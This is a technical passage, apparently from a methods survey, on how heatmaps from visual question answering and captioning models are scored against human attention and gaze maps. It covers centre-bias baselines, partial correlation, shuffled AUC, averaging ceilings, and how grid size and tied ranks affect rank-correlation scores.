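By this reasoning, sufficiency suits VQA-HAT better, because workers had to sharpen only as much of the image as they needed to answer the question. But if a model says "yellow" because of the word "banana", almost any heatmap would pass a sufficiency test. The researcher therefore also needs to measure comprehensiveness, and a different heatmap may score best on that measure.

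## Whether human maps are a sound reference

Even if a heatmap is faithful, comparing it with a human map helps us judge the model's evidence only if the human map marks the right evidence. But where people mark depends on how researchers collect the maps, and two people often differ even under the same method.

### What the sharpening game records

In the test by Das and colleagues, new workers answered almost as many questions correctly from the partly sharpened pictures as from fully sharp ones (78.7% against 80.0%). The two designs the researchers rejected led to lower accuracy.

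When workers did not know the answer, they often left the maps incomplete for counting questions and for yes/no questions that begin "Is there". A worker counting the players in a photograph cannot tell from the sharpened part whether the blurred part contains more. A worker who knows that the answer is "3" can keep looking until the third player turns up. Knowing that the answer to "Is there a dog?" is "no" probably helps less, because no particular region holds the evidence.

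People can answer some questions from the wording or from a blurred view. Das and colleagues report no accuracy for fully blurred pictures, so it is unclear how much of the 78.7% accuracy depends on the sharpened regions.

The test checks which regions a worker sharpened, but not their order of importance. Das and colleagues hoped that light strokes would capture early exploration and that later strokes would capture the focus on the answer. The rank correlation orders cells by how heavily they were sharpened, but the test doesn't show that the most heavily sharpened cell matters most.

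### Why no single map is correct

In the cat example from Das and colleagues, any region that contains the animal is enough to answer the question. The sharpening test can show that a map is sufficient, but many different maps would pass it, and they can correlate poorly with one another.

Suppose the cat covers 20 of the 196 cells. One worker sharpens only those cells, and another sharpens 80 cells evenly, including those 20. Both pictures show enough to answer the question, but the two maps have a rank correlation of only 0.41 if tied cells share their average rank. Breaking the ties at random lowers the expected score to 0.18. If the picture contains two cats of the same size and each worker sharpens a different one, the correlation with average ranks is −0.11.

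Annotators were told to sharpen as little as possible and were paid per task, which rewards speed. Both conditions discourage the 80-cell map, but neither gives a reason to prefer one of the two cats over the other. Das and colleagues doubt that pixels are the right units for defining a necessary region, and they leave open what should replace them.

Another approach is to combine many people's judgements. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, had ten workers outline the most representative areas of an object in each image. In the combined map, a pixel's value depends on how many workers selected it. If an image shows two cats, both could then receive some weight, though a model that used only one would still lose points.

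Mohseni and colleagues also trimmed the combined maps to the exact shape of the object to remove errors from imprecise mouse movements, but this removed any background that workers selected on purpose too, such as the sea around a shark. A model therefore gets no credit for using context, even if people consider that context good evidence. Mohseni and colleagues state that their benchmark is not meant to measure an explanation's fidelity to the model.

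### Search and justification

Workers who start from a blurred picture have to search it, and the map records where they searched. Park and colleagues argue that this makes VQA-HAT maps noisier, because a region stays in the map even if it turns out to be irrelevant. The VQA-X outlines avoid this problem because the annotators could see the whole picture.

But an outline does not record how the person who drew it reached the answer either. Park, Hendricks and colleagues note in *Attentive Explanations* (2016), an earlier version of the same work, that people's explanations do not necessarily match their initial reasoning. They distinguish introspective explanations, which reflect a decision process, from justifications, which give evidence for the decision. The VQA-X outlines are justifications, whereas a faithful heatmap is an introspective explanation.

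Park and colleagues could not measure the difference between sharpening and outlining by comparing both kinds of map for the same questions, because the two datasets had only nine question-answer pairs in common at the time of the preprint. They did score the same models on both datasets, before and after further training of the answering part on the written explanations, with all standard errors below 0.005.

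| Model's map | VQA-X, before | VQA-X, after | VQA-HAT, before | VQA-HAT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering map | 0.228 | 0.229 | 0.137 | 0.281 |
| Explanation map | 0.313 | 0.315 | 0.399 | 0.504 |

The further training made almost no difference to the scores against VQA-X, but against VQA-HAT it doubled the answering map's score and considerably improved the explanation map's. Whether a change to a model looks like progress can therefore depend on the choice of human reference. The two datasets share so few questions that we can't tell whether they disagree because of how people made the maps or because of the questions themselves.

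In *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023) varied how they collected human attention maps, though for image classification rather than VQA. They recorded where people looked spontaneously while categorising a picture, where they looked when asked to point with their eyes at relevant areas, and which areas they selected by hand. They compared all three kinds of map with Grad-CAM heatmaps.

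The hand-selected maps were the most similar to the heatmaps for pictures of single objects, and spontaneous gaze was the least similar for indoor scenes. For landscapes, similarity was equally low with all three methods. So no fixed correction for the collection method would work for every kind of picture.

Müller and colleagues give two reasons to distrust gaze as a record of the evidence people used. People look where they expect to find an object, so a gaze map can include places that did not matter, such as those where the object was absent. People can also recognise a scene at a glance, so the map can leave out places that helped them but that they never looked at directly.

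### How gaze changes with the task and the answer

Yang, Zheng and colleagues, in *HSI*, tracked the eyes of 20 people as they first viewed 160 images freely and later explained why a given label fitted each one. The participants focused more on a few key features when explaining than when viewing freely. Familiarity may account for some of this difference, since everyone had seen the images before explaining them.

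Among the 62 people who did the explanation task, those who looked around more widely tended to write better explanations (the correlation was 0.48 after controlling for English proficiency). The researchers therefore built their reference maps only from the people who explored more. This choice is defensible, but a reference built from the more focused group would have favoured different heatmaps.

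Whether people see the question or the image first may also matter. *HumanVQA* reports that gaze is diffuse when the image comes first and concentrates on relevant regions when the question does, although it calls its webcam recordings coarse and preliminary. People also miss things. Each of the 20 models in that study correctly answered between 32 and 71 of the 960 questions that most people got wrong even when they read the question first and had unlimited time. Many of these questions involved fine detail, and some targets may have been too small to make out on the screen. For such questions, a gaze map may show only where people looked without finding the answer.

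In *AiR*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2020) recorded gaze and answers from the same people. They objected that VQA-HAT maps may not reflect the attention of someone doing the task, because the workers who made them started from blurred pictures and already knew the answer. Their own participants read a question, viewed the image for three seconds through a headset with an eye tracker, and then answered. The objects relevant to each question covered at most 4% of the image, so finding them took some effort.

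Participants answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so Chen and colleagues could compare where people looked when they answered correctly and when they didn't. They scored each gaze map with a variant of NSS, averaging the rescaled values inside boxes around the relevant objects. For the step of reading off an object's attribute, such as its colour, the average was 4.17 for correct answers and 2.03 for incorrect ones. Across all eight kinds of reasoning step, the average was 1.4 to 2.1 times as high for correct answers. The two groups' overall distributions of gaze were almost identical (a correlation of 0.997), so centre bias doesn't explain the difference.

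Pooling the two groups lowers the figure only modestly in this dataset, from 4.17 to 3.95, because most answers were correct. Pooling would matter more for harder questions.

Gaze also changes over the three seconds. In the first second, people explored the image, and their gaze matched the relevant objects relatively poorly. The match improved in the second, especially for objects needed early in the reasoning. In the third, people who went on to answer correctly moved on to the objects needed for later steps, while the others' gaze became less accurate. A map that adds up all three seconds therefore mixes exploratory gaze with gaze at the evidence, much as maps from the sharpening game do.

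Two valid answers can also rest on different evidence. *Explaining Disagreement in Visual Question Answering Using Eye Tracking* (Hindennach, Shi and Bulling, 2024) examines VQA-MHUG, a gaze dataset with three people per question. In one example, participants were asked for the profession of the man on the right. One looked at his white collar and answered "priest", while another looked at a drum behind him and answered "drummer". An average of their maps would highlight both the collar and the drum, although neither person needed both.

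Such clear cases were uncommon. People gave different answers to 2,119 of the 3,990 questions, but many differences were only synonyms or spelling mistakes. Hindennach and colleagues inspected the 702 questions that received three different answers and found 45 in which gaze explained the disagreement. Because they searched by eye and required visible differences between the maps, 45 is not an estimate of how often people rely on different evidence. They also found people who gave the same answer after looking at different things.

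Giving every worker the same answer, as in VQA-HAT, avoids mixing the evidence for "priest" with the evidence for "drummer". But a model that answers "drummer" may then score low against a map made for "priest".

### What the human ceiling measures

Because people's maps differ, researchers often compare a model's score with the human ceiling, which is the rank correlation between different people's maps. The ceiling is 0.623 between individual VQA-HAT workers, but *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* reports only 0.272 and 0.248 between individual gaze maps in its two captioning tasks.

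The studies set different tasks, so the gap doesn't mean that people agree less about evidence in one than in the other. All the VQA-HAT workers for a question had the same question and answer. In the captioning task with the ceiling of 0.272, each participant chose a person in the picture and described what that person was paying attention to, so two participants could look at different people and both do the task properly. In the other captioning task, they described the whole scene. An individual gaze map also has only a few fixations, so the ranking of the many places the person never looked at is largely uninformative.

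A low ceiling makes a high percentage easier to reach. In the task about people's attention, the best of the four trained captioning models scored 0.243, or 89% of the ceiling. A map that only marked the outlines of every person in the picture reached 98%. A map close to this ceiling predicts one person's gaze almost as well as another person's gaze does, which is not a demanding standard when people differ so much.

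### How averaging changes the ceiling

Suppose again, as in the estimate for HAN, that each person's map is a shared pattern plus independent noise, and that two people's maps correlate at $r$. The average of $k$ people's maps then correlates with one further person's map at

$$c_k = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r + (1-r)/k}}$$

When $k = 1$, $c_k$ equals $r$, and as $k$ grows, it approaches $\sqrt{r}$. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations, but it shows how much averaging matters.

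| Maps averaged | VQA-HAT ($r$ = 0.623) | Gaze while captioning ($r$ = 0.272) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Very many | 0.79 | 0.52 |

HAN's score of 0.668 is above the ceiling set by single annotators, but slightly below the 0.69 expected from the average of just two people's maps. Exceeding that ceiling therefore doesn't mean HAN finds the evidence better than people do.

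Using the average map as the reference also changes the model's score. The table below applies the same assumptions to the captioning model that scored 0.243, in the task with 27 participants. The first row contains reported values, and the other rows are estimates.

| Model compared with | Source of the ceiling | Model's score | Ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's map | Pairs of individuals | 0.243 | 0.272 | 89% |
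| Each person's map | The pattern everyone shares | 0.243 | 0.52 | 47% |
| Average of all 27 maps | Averages of two half-groups | 0.44 | 0.83 | 53% |
| Average of all 27 maps | Pairs of individuals | 0.44 | 0.272 | About 160% |

The model's map is the same in every row. The model looks better than people in the last row only because its score is measured against averaged maps, while the ceiling comes from individual ones. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* avoids this mistake. For five additional measures, it scores the models against averaged maps and bases the ceiling on how well the average map from a random half of the participants predicts the average map from the other half.

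Its gaze data also show how much averaging raises agreement. The average maps from the two captioning tasks correlate at 0.658, far above the 0.272 and 0.248 between individuals doing the same task. Under the formula's assumptions, the two averages would have correlated at about 0.89 if the task had made no difference. The task therefore appears to change where people look, although the low correlations between individuals would make this hard to see without averaging.

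With enough viewers, researchers can directly measure a ceiling for averaged maps. Sirotkina (2026) did this in *Human versus Computer Vision* with webcam recordings of 2,993 US adults looking at news images. She combined the gaze of 256 people who had seen an image and tested how well the combined map predicted another viewer's gaze. Her score is the probability that a map ranks a place the viewer looked at above a place where people had looked in other images. Using places from other images corrects for centre bias. The combined map got about five more of these comparisons right per 100 than a map that marks only the centre. Deep networks trained to predict gaze achieved between 70% and 100% of that gain.

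These viewers had no question to answer, so Sirotkina's ceiling cannot be applied to VQA. VQA-HAT has only three maps for each validation question, too few to measure a similar ceiling.

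## What maps that ignore the question can score

The human ceiling is an upper reference for a score. The lower reference is usually zero, the expected score of a map that ranks the cells at random. A map that ignores the question, and even the picture, can still score far above zero because people's maps have a lot in common whatever the question.

### A map that is highest in the middle

Das and colleagues compared the human maps with an artificial map weighted towards the centre of the picture. This map is the same for every question, yet its mean rank correlation with the human maps is 0.458. That is 74% of the correlation between two people's maps (0.623) and well above that of the best VQA attention map (0.264). The central map also correlates at 0.877 with the Judd saliency maps, which explains much of the Judd maps' high correlation with the human maps.

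The 0.458 also gives a rough estimate of how well two unrelated human maps would agree. If they share only a preference for the centre, their expected correlation is about 0.458 × 0.458, or 0.21. A worker's map for one photograph would then score about as well on a different photograph and question as ALBEF's Grad-CAM heatmaps (0.205), and better than the 0.136 that Selvaraju and colleagues reported.

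Centre bias probably has several causes. *Stimulus Center Bias Persists Irrespective of Its Position on the Display* calls it perhaps the most established phenomenon in eye-tracking studies, and suggests that photographers contribute to it by framing their subjects near the middle. Das and colleagues suggest that the VQA-HAT maps have this bias because people wrote the questions while looking at the pictures and tended to ask about prominent objects, which are often in the middle.

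If that is right, some of the agreement is legitimate. When a question is about a tennis player in the middle of the photograph, a good heatmap should have high values there. But a heatmap that always has high values in the middle gets the same credit for it.

Models may not share people's bias towards the centre. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, people's gaze favoured the centre both when they searched for a target and when they viewed images freely, but the models' predictions favoured it only for free viewing. A model with a definite task may therefore score lower just because its map is less central than people's gaze.

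### Dropping the central human maps

To correct for centre bias, Das and colleagues removed every human map that correlated positively with the central map. They then scored the models against the remaining maps.

| Map | Mean rank correlation, reduced set | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| SAN-2 | 0.038 | 0.011 |
| HieCoAtt, word level | 0.062 | 0.012 |
| HieCoAtt, phrase level | 0.048 | 0.010 |
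| HieCoAtt, question level | 0.114 | 0.012 |
| Judd saliency | −0.063 | 0.009 |

The two 2016 versions of the paper interpret these numbers differently. The preprint calls it "promising" that the trends among the VQA models stay the same, while the conference version says the same trends confirm that the models do not attend to the same regions as people. Both versions conclude that, after discounting centre bias, VQA attention maps agree with human attention better than task-independent saliency does.

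That last conclusion is doubtful, because the reduced set reverses the centre bias instead of removing it. Every remaining human map has a zero or negative correlation with the central map, so the central map must score zero or less on this set. Any heatmap that puts more weight near the centre also scores lower for doing so.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for Judd saliency. Write $\rho_{mh}$ for the rank correlation between a heatmap and a human map, $\rho_{mc}$ for the heatmap's correlation with the central map, and $\rho_{hc}$ for the human map's. Then

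$$\rho_{mh} = \rho_{mc}\,\rho_{hc} + e$$

where $e$ is the agreement that the centre does not account for. Putting the averages for the full validation set into this equation gives 0.497 = 0.877 × 0.458 + 0.095, so $e$ is about 0.095.

Das and colleagues do not report how many human maps they kept, but the standard errors rose from 0.004 to 0.009–0.012. If the scores vary about as much as before, between a ninth and a fifth of the maps remained. If an eighth remained, and the human maps' correlations with the central map were normally distributed, the remaining maps' correlations would average about −0.20. With $e$ unchanged, Judd saliency should then score 0.877 × (−0.20) + 0.095, or about −0.08, and the reported score is −0.063. The selection alone would therefore produce about the same fall from 0.497, even if Judd saliency picked out the relevant objects as well as it did before.

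HieCoAtt's question-level map scores 0.114, more than nine standard errors above zero, on a set where the central map scores zero or less. A preference for the centre cannot explain that score, so the map must share something else with the human maps. Its lead over SAN-2 also grew, from 0.015 to 0.076. HieCoAtt's map may be less central than SAN-2's and so lose less, which could explain part of that growth. The other three attention maps changed places, but the differences between them are within the margin of error.

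Dropping maps changes the sample in other ways too. More of the remaining questions are probably about backgrounds and objects near the edge. For example, people sharpened the floor to answer "What type is the surface?" Models may find these questions harder or easier than the rest. Careless maps may also be more common in the reduced set, since a worker who rubbed the wrong part of the picture is more likely to produce a map that avoids the middle. Agreement between two people might then be below 0.623 on this set. Das and colleagues give no human score for it, so it is hard to say how low 0.114 is.

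### Four captioning models and a centre baseline

*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* scores several maps that ignore the task alongside its models. The researchers built four captioning models, each combining an image encoder with a decoder that writes the caption. The encoder was either a convolutional network (CNN) or a vision transformer (ViT), and the decoder was either an LSTM, which is a recurrent network, or a Transformer. All four had the same training data and settings, but the Transformer decoders were larger and deeper than the LSTMs.

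The test images were 200 COCO photographs, each with at least one visible person. Of the 49 participants, 22 did the scene-description task and 27 did the task about a person's attention. The models did the same two tasks.

The researchers made a centre baseline for each image by averaging all participants' gaze on the other 199 images, so the map contains no information about the image on which it is scored. In the scene-description task, this baseline reached 94% of the human ceiling, while the best of the four models, the CNN with the LSTM, reached 89%. In the task about a person's attention, the baseline reached only 74%, probably because participants had to look at particular people and objects wherever they were in the image. Both models with LSTM decoders scored higher than the baseline in that task.

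The two LSTM models, which agreed best with people, spread their attention almost uniformly (over about 195 of 196 patches). Since only the order of the patches counts, a slight decrease in attention from the centre of the picture to its edges is enough to give them a human-like ranking. The LSTM models' maps did resemble the centre baseline more, with correlations of 0.55 (CNN) and 0.41 (ViT), against 0.35 and 0.21 for the Transformer models. The researchers also suggest that diffuse maps may match human attention because they cover the glances people make while exploring a picture, before they decide what to say about it.

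The LSTM models also changed their attention least between the two tasks. The correlation between a model's two maps of the same image was 0.745 and 0.767 for the LSTM models, and 0.344 and 0.349 for the Transformer models. For people's averaged maps it was 0.658, and the researchers conclude that the LSTM models adapt less than people do. But noise in the gaze data lowers the human correlation, which makes people seem to adapt more than they do. By the estimate in the previous section, the human averages would have correlated at about 0.89 even if the task had made no difference. Dividing 0.658 by 0.89 to correct for this gives 0.74, so the LSTM models may adapt about as much as people, and the Transformer models considerably more.

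Blurring the models' maps improved all the scores. The researchers tried eleven amounts of blur, chose the best one for each model and task on one set of images, and calculated the scores on another. The gains ranged from 3.5 points of the human ceiling (CNN with LSTM, attention task) to 14.4 points (CNN with Transformer, scene description). The order of the four models stayed the same. Blurring adds no information about the image, so part of a raw score depends on whether a heatmap is as smooth as the human maps.

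### Controlling for the centre with partial correlation

The researchers then asked how well each model predicted gaze beyond what the centre baseline predicts. They used a partial rank correlation, which keeps every human map and subtracts the agreement that the centre accounts for. With the same symbols as above, the standard formula is

$$\rho_{mh\cdot c} = \frac{\rho_{mh} - \rho_{mc}\,\rho_{hc}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{mc}^2)(1-\rho_{hc}^2)}}$$

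Suppose a heatmap correlates at 0.30 with a human map, and the human map correlates at 0.50 with the centre. If the heatmap correlates at 0.60 with the centre, the numerator is 0.30 − 0.60 × 0.50 = 0, so the partial correlation is zero. If it correlates at only 0.20 with the centre, the partial correlation is 0.24. Both heatmaps have the same ordinary score, but only the second still correlates with the human map after controlling for the centre.

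The researchers computed this for each participant and image, and recomputed the human ceiling the same way. The ceiling fell from 0.248 to 0.203 for scene description and from 0.272 to 0.237 for the attention task. The table gives each score as a share of the matching ceiling.

| Map | Scene description, raw | Scene description, partial | Attention task, raw | Attention task, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
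| CNN with LSTM | 89% | 54% | 89% | 68% |
| ViT with LSTM | 83% | 63% | 81% | 66% |
| CNN with Transformer | 61% | 48% | 74% | 54% |
| ViT with Transformer | 48% | 36% | 57% | 52% |
| Centre baseline | 94% | −3% | 74% | −2% |
| GBVS saliency | 92% | 21% | 76% | 20% |
| Edge energy | 80% | 66% | 67% | 53% |
| Outlines of people | 80% | 72% | 98% | 92% |
| Molmo | 94% | 89% | 86% | 78% |

In scene description, the ViT with the LSTM overtakes the CNN with the LSTM. The order in the attention task does not change. Edge energy, which only measures how much edge each patch contains, now beats all four trained models in scene description. That comparison slightly favors edge energy, because the researchers gave the edge map its best amount of blur and left the models' maps unblurred.

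Molmo, a much larger pretrained model, is the clearest example of a difference that the raw score doesn't show. In scene description, its raw correlation is 0.234, almost the same as the centre baseline's 0.233. After the correction, Molmo's correlation is 0.180 and the centre baseline's is zero.

Most of the score of GBVS, a saliency model that marks places unlike the rest of the picture, comes from its maps' similarity to the centre baseline, with which they correlate at 0.93. A saliency map can therefore be little more than a central map, so a model that beats both the centre baseline and a saliency map has not necessarily passed two separate tests.

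Although the centre baseline is strong, the researchers point out that all four models still agree with human gaze after the correction. They conclude that the models carry image-specific information that the centre baseline lacks, but that the advantage is smaller than it appears from the raw scores. LSTM decoders also keep their advantage over Transformers in all four comparisons, although it is no longer statistically significant with the CNN encoder in scene description.

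A heatmap can contain information about the image without containing any about the task. The outlines of people in COCO's annotations are the same whatever anyone asks about the picture, yet they reach 92% of the corrected ceiling in the attention task, more than any model. Similarly, in VQA, a heatmap that always highlighted the most prominent object would pass a test that controls only for the centre.

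Applying the formula to the averages from Das and colleagues (0.497, 0.877 and 0.458) gives a partial correlation of about 0.22 for Judd saliency. Using averages makes this approximate, but for the CNN with the LSTM in scene description, the same method gives 0.116, close to the 0.109 that the researchers computed image by image.

With the centre controlled for, HieCoAtt's question-level map (raw score 0.264) would match 0.22 only if its correlation with the central map were about 0.15 or lower. All four captioning models correlated more strongly with the centre than that. Judd saliency may therefore still agree with people better than the VQA attention maps do under this control, the opposite of what the reduced set suggested.

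Partial correlation can also score a heatmap too low when the evidence really is in the middle of the picture, so it is best to report the raw and partial scores together.

### Shuffled AUC

Researchers who predict human gaze often use a different correction, shuffled AUC. The ordinary AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a map gives a higher value to a place where someone looked than to a place chosen at random from the rest of the image. A map with no information scores 0.5. Shuffled AUC, like Sirotkina's score for news images, uses places where people looked in other images as the comparison, so a map gains nothing from giving the centre higher values.

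In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) scored several simple maps on 300 photographs that 39 people had viewed freely. A map that marked only the center of each image scored 0.78 on ordinary AUC, almost as high as one person's gaze used to predict everyone else's (0.80). On shuffled AUC, the center map fell to 0.51 and the single person's gaze to 0.64, against an estimated limit of 0.81 for a very large group of observers.

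Shuffled AUC can overcorrect for centre bias. If everybody looks at a dog in the middle of the picture, the comparison places are in the middle too, and a map that correctly highlights the dog may score little better than chance. Bylinskii and colleagues stress that the measure penalises maps that include a centre bias, so two models can swap ranks just because one includes it. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (2020) adds that shuffled AUC may favour "anti-center" maps, which put more weight near the edges. The reduced set of Das and colleagues has a similar problem.

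A result that holds under both shuffled AUC and partial correlation is more convincing than one that holds under only one of them. In the captioning study, each LSTM model also scored higher than the Transformer model with the same encoder on shuffled AUC, in both tasks. Shuffled AUC requires a cut-off for which places count as looked at, and the researchers used the top 5% of pixels in the averaged gaze map. A VQA-HAT map would need a similar cut-off.

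Another option is information gain, which measures in bits how much better a map predicts each fixation than a central map does. But it treats the heatmap as a set of probabilities, so a zero where somebody looked greatly lowers the score. In tests by Bylinskii and colleagues, one person's gaze map scored −8.49 bits, compared with 0 for the central map. Grad-CAM heatmaps contain many zeros, so they would need smoothing first.

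### Baselines for a heatmap score

Each baseline below has more in common with the human maps than the one before it. The scores are rank correlations.

| Baseline | What it shares with the human map | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in random order | Nothing | 0.000 on VQA-HAT |
| One person's map for another image | Smoothness and general habits | About 0.21 on VQA-HAT (estimate) |
| Central map | The average preference for the centre | 0.458 on VQA-HAT |
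| Judd saliency | The centre and eye-catching objects | 0.497 on VQA-HAT |
| People's map for another question about the same image | General habits and whatever attracts people in that image | 0.709 on pooled gaze |

A map with cells in random order is a poor stand-in for a heatmap because neighbouring cells in a real heatmap have similar values. Koussis, Pang and colleagues (2025) explain the problem for maps of brain activity in *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation*: smooth maps behave as if they had fewer independent points than they do, so large correlations arise by chance more often.

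When the cells of a 14×14 grid are randomly ordered, chance scores have a standard deviation of about 0.07, as calculated earlier. If both maps instead consist of 2×2 blocks of nearly equal cells, each has in effect only 49 points, and the standard deviation doubles to about 0.14. A correlation of 0.25 on a single picture would be very surprising with randomly ordered cells but fairly ordinary with blocks.

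Koussis and colleagues therefore compare a brain map with artificial maps that are equally smooth but otherwise unrelated. Matching the smoothness is difficult. For very smooth simulated maps, two existing methods found a significant correlation between unrelated maps 12% and 36% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Koussis and colleagues' method stayed at about 5%.

Smoothness widens the spread of chance scores but leaves their average at zero, so it matters most for single images and small samples. Averaging over the 1,374 VQA-HAT questions largely cancels this variation, but centre bias raises the average itself, however many questions there are. A human map from another image is a baseline that accounts for both effects, since it has realistic smoothness and centre bias.

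A single map from another image is fairly easy to beat because it also contains details specific to that image. In tests by Bylinskii and colleagues, such a map had a Pearson correlation of 0.20 with people's gaze, compared with 0.38 for a central map. To test whether a heatmap beats a fixed habit, a researcher should use the central map or an average of many people's maps for other images.

The central map's score varies a lot between datasets, so researchers need to score it on the same data as the heatmaps. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) includes it in the pointing game. Always pointing at the centre hit the right object 69.6% of the time on the PASCAL VOC photographs but only 27.8% on COCO. Grad-CAM reached 86.6% and 54.2% with the same network. Deconvolution scored 67.5% on PASCAL VOC, slightly worse than always pointing at the centre,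 a shortfall that would be easy to miss without the centre baseline.

The most demanding baseline is a human map for a different question about the same picture. In *Attention in Reasoning*, the longer version of their eye-tracking study, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) pooled all participants' gaze into one map per question. For 299 images with at least two questions each, they found a rank correlation of 0.709 between the maps for the two questions. A heatmap could therefore ignore the question and still agree very well with people's gaze on this dataset.

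Chen and colleagues also found that agreement between questions fell from 0.678 in the first second of viewing to 0.536 in the second and 0.439 in the third, as people moved on from exploring the image. Gaze from the last second is therefore a better reference for testing whether a heatmap depends on the question.

A heatmap can be scored against the human map for its own question and against the human map for another question about the same picture. Subtracting the second score from the first would cancel most of what comes from the centre and from prominent objects. VQA-HAT's validation set is probably too small for this. It covers 1,374 of the 121,512 validation questions in the VQA dataset, which has three questions per picture. If Das and colleagues chose the questions at random, only about 15 pictures have human maps for two or more questions. The training set would have more than 11,000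 such pictures, but most VQA models were trained on those questions.

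## How grid size, ties and sign change the score

Two researchers can score the same heatmap against the same human map and get very different rank correlations, sometimes with opposite signs, if they use different grid sizes or handle tied cells or negative values differently.

### A shift of one cell

In an invented example, worked here, a human map $H$ and a heatmap $M$ each cover a 4×4 grid:

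$$H=\begin{pmatrix}8&0&6&0\\0&0&0&0\\4&0&2&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&8&0&6\\0&0&0&0\\0&4&0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The grid is divided into four 2×2 blocks. The blocks have the values 8, 6, 4 and 2 in both maps, but each value is in the top-left cell of its block in the human map and in the bottom-right cell in the heatmap.

Ranks start from the lowest value, and tied cells share their average rank. In each map, the 12 zeros have rank 6.5 and the other four cells have ranks 13 to 16. The mean rank is 8.5, and the squared deviations from it add up to 197. The correlation also requires multiplying the two maps' deviations cell by cell and adding the products. The eight cells that are zero in both maps contribute 8 × 4 = 32. The other eight are each zero in one map and ranked 13 to 16 in the other, and they contribute −96. The correlation is therefore −64/197, or about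 −0.32.

If a researcher averages each block before correlating the maps, both maps become 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and the correlation is 1. Other ways of comparing the same maps give other scores.

| How the maps are compared (worked here, average ranks) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Cell by cell, 4×4 | −0.32 |
| Averaged over the four 2×2 blocks | 1.00 |
| Averaged over the four rows | −0.89 |
| Heatmap averaged over blocks and enlarged again, human map at 4×4 | 0.08 |

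The correlation between two quantities measured over areas depends on how large the areas are and where their boundaries run. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem, and it is closely associated with Stan Openshaw. The 2×2 blocks and the rows both divide the grid into four areas of four cells, but one division gives a correlation of 1 and the other gives −0.89.

A coarser grid can lower the score. Suppose both maps start with 10 in the top-left cell of every block and 0 elsewhere. In the human map, all cells in the four blocks are then raised by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. In the heatmap, the same amounts are added in reverse order. The rank correlation is 0.16 across individual cells but −1 across block averages.

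The choice of a 14×14 grid determines how precisely a heatmap has to match human attention. On a 640×480 photograph, an error of one cell is about 46 pixels horizontally or 34 vertically. On the 7×7 grid that Ray and colleagues used, the same error disappears if both cells fall within the same larger cell. Neither grid is the correct one, but scores from different grids are not comparable.

### Enlarging a coarse map

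Some researchers avoid shrinking the human map by enlarging the heatmap instead. This adds values to correlate but no information about the model. Suppose a researcher expands each cell of two 14×14 maps into an 18×18 block of identical pixels. If tied values share their average rank, the correlation stays exactly the same, because every rank changes by the same linear rule. But the number of values rises from 196 to 63,504, so the standard deviation of chance scores used in a standard significance test falls from 0.07 to 0.004. A correlation of 0.02 on one picture would then look five standard deviations above chance.

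With bilinear interpolation, pixels within a former cell do differ from one another, but only because the program blends neighbouring cells.

Enlarging the heatmap can also lower the score if the human map keeps its fine detail. In the last row of the table, the block averages agree perfectly, but the correlation is only 0.08 because the enlarged heatmap has no information about how the human values vary within each block. A model with a 7×7 map may therefore score lower than one with a 14×14 map only because its grid is coarser. Shrinking both heatmaps to the coarser grid makes the comparison fairer, but it discards any real advantage of the finer map.

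### Tolerance for small shifts

In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) examine a similar problem in tests of heatmap stability. Researchers change an image too slightly for people to notice, then compare the heatmaps from before and after, often using Spearman's coefficient or counting how many of the highest-valued pixels the two heatmaps share. Kamath and colleagues object that these measures penalise a shift of one or two pixels as if the heatmap had moved to a different part of the image.

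Their alternative counts a top pixel as matched if one of the other map's top pixels lies within a small window around it. On two datasets of small images, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, about 40% of the top pixels still matched under the strict count after an attack designed to disturb the heatmaps, and more than 90% matched with a 3×3 window. The tolerant count can never be lower than the strict one, so the increase alone does not show that it is the better measure. Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of heatmaps, and report that about 70% of the responses agreed with the tolerant measure. But they counted several kinds of response as agreement, including responses that the two maps looked different but both related to the image.

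One method for rank correlation replaces each pixel's value with the average over its window before ranking. With a 3×3 window, this raises the correlation in the 4×4 example from −0.32 to 0.14. Unlike averaging over blocks, this method does not depend on where block boundaries fall.

The window size has to suit the grid, however. Kamath and colleagues worked with individual pixels, whereas a 3×3 window on a 14×14 grid covers about 137×103 pixels of a 640×480 photograph, enough to merge a tennis player's racket with their face. Shrinking the maps to 14×14 already removes the effect of most shifts of a pixel or two, so a comparison with human maps needs less extra tolerance.

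### Ties against an outlined region

Ties limit the score that even a perfect heatmap can reach. The simplest case is a human map that only separates marked cells from unmarked ones. The derivation below assumes a large grid of $n$ cells, a fraction $p$ of them marked, and a heatmap without ties.

AUC here is the probability that the heatmap gives a random marked cell a higher value than a random unmarked one, so it is 1 for a perfect heatmap and ½ for a random one.

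1. With average ranks, all marked cells share one rank and all unmarked cells share another. The two ranks differ by $n/2$, so the human ranks have a standard deviation of $\frac{n}{2}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.
2. The heatmap's ranks are the numbers 1 to $n$, with a standard deviation of about $n/\sqrt{12}$.
3. In the heatmap, the mean rank of the marked cells exceeds that of the unmarked cells by $n(\text{AUC}-\tfrac12)$.
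4. The covariance of the two sets of ranks is $p(1-p)$ times the two differences, or $p(1-p)\cdot\frac{n}{2}\cdot n(\text{AUC}-\tfrac12)$.

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

$$\rho_{\text{average}} = 2\sqrt{3p(1-p)}\,\left(\text{AUC}-\tfrac12\right)$$

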